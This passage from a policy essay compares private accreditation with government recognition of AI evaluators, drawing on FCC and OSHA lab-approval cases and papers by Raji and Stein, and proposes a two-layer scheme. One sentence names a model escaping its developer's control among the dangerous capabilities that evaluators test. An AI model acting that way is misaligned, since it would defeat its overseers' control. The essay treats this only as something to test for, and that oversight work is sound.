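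If the number of products stays the same, laboratories elsewhere will have to test all of them instead of 18 percent, more than five times as many as now. The FCC has allowed about two years for this. China's Commerce Ministry said the change would raise costs and slow deliveries, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026). The ministry also said Washington had responded negatively to its proposals for a mutual recognition agreement, and it threatened further measures.

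China has an obvious interest in the matter, but the prediction about costs is plausible. The ban will remove honest laboratories in Shenzhen along with dishonest ones, whoever owns them. Carr's concern about stolen designs may justify that, but no accreditation body could have made such a judgment about countries.

### Two papers on who should approve AI auditors

Raji and colleagues were among the first to compare AI auditing with a wide range of older audit systems. They use "accreditation" for approval that usually comes from a nongovernmental body and "licensing" for approval by the public sector, so OSHA's recognition is closer to licensing in their terms. They gave three reasons why accreditation through a professional organization might be preferable:

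1. Demand for AI audits was likely to grow quickly, and licensing tends to reduce the supply of services.
2. AI auditing needed more scale, expertise and agility than government agencies had.
3. Choosing accreditation doesn't rule out government oversight, since a public body can supervise the auditors.

The paper's evidence on licensing is weaker than its first reason suggests. It cites studies of accountants, dentists and teachers, several of which found that stricter licensing made little difference to quality. Licensing laws govern which individuals may practice a profession, whereas OSHA approves organizations, revisits them and limits what each may test. The studies are therefore weak evidence of whether OSHA's method works. The paper also dealt mostly with automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and much less with dangerous capabilities.

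They saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. They also proposed an oversight board that could punish auditors for breaking the rules. A program with all of these powers would control auditors more tightly than OSHA controls its laboratories.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) addressed frontier models more directly. It compared nine American and European systems for checking companies, in fields such as aviation, accounting and nuclear cybersecurity. Governments did more of the checking themselves where an error could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive.

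They concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most dangerous tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could review a company's governance and most of its security, and run tests that only involve sending questions to a model and reading the answers. The government would supervise these auditors and accredit their expertise. To address the earlier paper's point about weak agencies, the proposal calls for governments to build the capacity they lack. They estimated that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of staff.

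The paper described who does the checking in each industry but, by its own account, did not measure how well the checking works. It treated the testing of radio devices as low in danger and sensitivity, and therefore suitable for private auditors. Within a year, the FCC was calling the laboratories that do this testing a national security risk because of the confidential information they see. The paper's categories may still be right, but an agency can misjudge which category a test belongs in.

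Later proposals split along similar lines, with Brundage and colleagues favoring private accreditation and the FRONTIER Act federal licenses.

### The case for recognition

The best reason for a government to approve evaluators itself is that assessing them can require dangerous knowledge. Some evaluators test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. To judge whether they can do this, an assessor needs to know what a useful answer looks like. Some of that knowledge is classified, and a private accreditation body has no general right to see it. The FCC's experience supports this argument. Accreditation had established that laboratories could measure radio signals, but the FCC needed information from other parts of the government to decide which laboratory owners were a threat.

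The small number of evaluators also favors recognition, though less clearly. An accreditation body can spread the cost of training assessors over hundreds of laboratories that measure radio emissions. If only ten organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous biology, the accreditation body might struggle to find a qualified assessor who doesn't work for one of them. A government agency would have the same difficulty, but it could train its own people without recovering the cost from ten customers. It would also have a much lighter workload than OSHA's small staff has.

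A government agency is supposed to be more accountable to the public than a private accreditation body. OSHA publishes its proposed decisions and takes comments, which accreditation bodies don't usually do. Yet OSHA did not explain in its two revocation notices what the laboratories had done wrong. The FCC, by contrast, gave the ownership figures in the Shenzhen case and the number of suspicious registrations in the Dongguan case. An agency can therefore be more open than a private body, but a law should require that openness.

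Recognition also lets an agency write criteria for a particular danger. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to protect confidential information, which is adequate for a power supply's design, but it doesn't specify how securely an evaluator must guard a model with its safeguards switched off. An accreditation body could check stricter requirements if an agency wrote them and they weren't secret, so this supports having the government write the criteria more than having it do the assessments.

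### The case for accreditation

Accreditation should be faster than government recognition, because an accreditation body can hire more assessors as fees come in, while an agency has to request funding. This difference matters because OSHA's delays are long. But the FCC acted quickly in the Shenzhen case, which shows that an agency can move fast when its rules are clear. Accreditation bodies also lack an accepted standard for assessing frontier model tests, so the first few evaluators would probably wait a long time by either route.

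Accreditation has the advantage of international reach. Developers release models in dozens of countries at once, and an evaluator that needed separate approval from each government would spend much of its time being assessed. A shared accreditation could spare it most of that work, but only while governments accept each other's accredited testers. The FCC is about to stop accepting accredited laboratories in China, and in 2010 OSHA declined to accept ILAC accreditation as a substitute for its own assessment.

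Both cases count against the claim that accreditation avoids political pressure. The FCC relied on accreditation more than almost any other agency, yet its laboratories were still caught in a dispute between the US and Chinese governments. An agency that gives accreditation legal force can also withdraw that force. OSHA, by contrast, refused a request even though it had come up in meetings between cabinet officials and the European Commission. It could cite a legal standard as a reason to refuse, regardless of who was asking.

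Officials could also abuse recognition by removing an evaluator from the list because they disliked its findings, which might deter other evaluators from reporting unwelcome results. A private accreditation body can better resist such pressure from a government, although it may be less able to resist pressure from a large customer. The best protection under either system is probably a short list of permitted grounds for removal, with written reasons and a right to appeal to someone outside the organization that made the decision.

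Cost is a weaker argument against government recognition than it first appears. OSHA's program cost about $1 million a year, which is little for a national government, and the low budget was one cause of its delays. Stein and colleagues estimated hundreds of staff, but for an agency that does much of the testing itself. Recognizing other evaluators takes far fewer people. If an agency recognized six evaluators and examined each one twice a year, with four people spending three weeks on each examination, the work would take 144 person-weeks a year, or about three full-time employees. If preparing blind tests added three times as much work, the agency would need about twelve.

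### Combining the two

Each side's arguments apply better to some tests than to others. An evaluator that checks how often a model gives wrong drug doses needs good records and a sound method, but no secret information. An evaluator that tests whether the model could design a new virus also needs expert biologists, strong security and perhaps government clearances. It would make sense to require both evaluators to be accredited, but only the second to be recognized by the government.

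Accreditation would be the minimum for any evaluator whose results count under the law. An existing body such as A2LA or NVLAP would assess the evaluator's record-keeping, complaints procedure and evidence that its methods work. A state or foreign government could accept the same accreditation, so the evaluator wouldn't have to prove these things repeatedly.

An agency such as CAISI would then decide whether to recognize the evaluator for tests of the most dangerous capabilities. These would include helping with biological and chemical weapons, advanced hacking, and escaping the developer's control. The agency would leave the ordinary paperwork to the accreditation body and concentrate on what accreditation covers badly. It would give the evaluator blind tests, try to break into the evaluator's computers, examine its owners and clients, and attach conditions to recognition where it found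 a problem. Government testers would keep the work that depends on classified information.

Recognition should also cover anyone who audits how a developer protects its model weights. Stein and colleagues would leave most security audits to private auditors because other industries have long experience with them. But an auditor who finds a way to steal a frontier model's weights knows something a hostile government would pay a lot for, so the agency should know who owns that auditor.

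### Where the combination could fail

With two layers of approval, each body may assume the other has checked. In the Dongguan case, an accreditation body, a certifier and the FCC all had some responsibility for the laboratory, but it still submitted copied data. An AI agency should write down which body checks what. It should also repeat some of the accreditation body's checks on a random sample of evaluations, reading the original records as well as the report. The accreditation body would have to send the agency its full findings, which it would normally keep confidential, and report any suspicion of fraud at once.

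The boundary between ordinary and dangerous tests will also be hard to draw. A developer in a hurry would prefer to call its test ordinary to avoid the agency's queue. Models' capabilities also change, so a coding test that was harmless last year might now reveal whether a model can attack a power grid. The FCC deals with a similar problem by keeping an updated list of new technologies that need its guidance. An AI agency could keep a similar list, based on what the evaluator will see and handle rather than what the developer calls the test. If an ordinary test turned up a dangerous result, the evaluator should have to stop and bring in a recognized evaluator.

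Delay could also defeat the purpose of recognition, because an agency that took two years to recognize a biology evaluator would leave developers with nobody to hire. Approving applications automatically when a deadline passes, a common remedy for slow agencies, would be reckless for an organization that wants to handle instructions for making weapons. It would be safer for government testers to do the testing until the agency decides. CAISI could not do this for long with its present capacity, and the agency's budget would have to cover their work.

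Requiring two approvals might also reduce the number of evaluators, the danger that Raji and colleagues saw in licensing. A nonprofit with ten employees could spend months preparing for an accreditation visit and then start again with the agency. The government could pay for small evaluators' first accreditation, and the agency could accept the accreditation body's documents in their original format.

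Politics is the hardest of these problems to fix. An agency that can exclude evaluators on security grounds may use that power against a country rather than a particular risk. The United States might refuse evaluators from any country that doesn't accept American ones, as the FCC is doing with laboratories, and other governments might retaliate. Manufacturers that lose a laboratory can turn to others, but so few people can test a frontier model for the worst dangers that losing even two or three foreign evaluators could leave some tests undone. A law could limit such exclusions by requiring the agency to show that a specific evaluator poses a risk that conditions can't control, though a legislature that wanted to exclude a country could change the law.
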